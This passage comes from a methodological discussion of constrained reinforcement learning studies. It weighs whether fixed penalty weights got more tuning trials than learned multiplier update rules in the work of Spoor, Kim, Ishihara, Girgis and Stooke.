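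In most other comparisons, the fixed weights received more trials than the learned ones. Spoor and colleagues tested 25 multipliers per task but only one configuration of each update rule, and Kim and colleagues counted nine runs for fixed weights and three for learned ones. These counts leave out any earlier tuning of the constrained method's own settings. Ishihara and colleagues, for example, report their multiplier's step size and update interval but not how many alternatives they tried. Girgis and colleagues, however, tested only two sets of fixed weights in their driving experiment, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

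The reward-scaling test of Stooke and colleagues avoids this difficulty, because unequal tuning can't explain differences between runs with the same task and gains.
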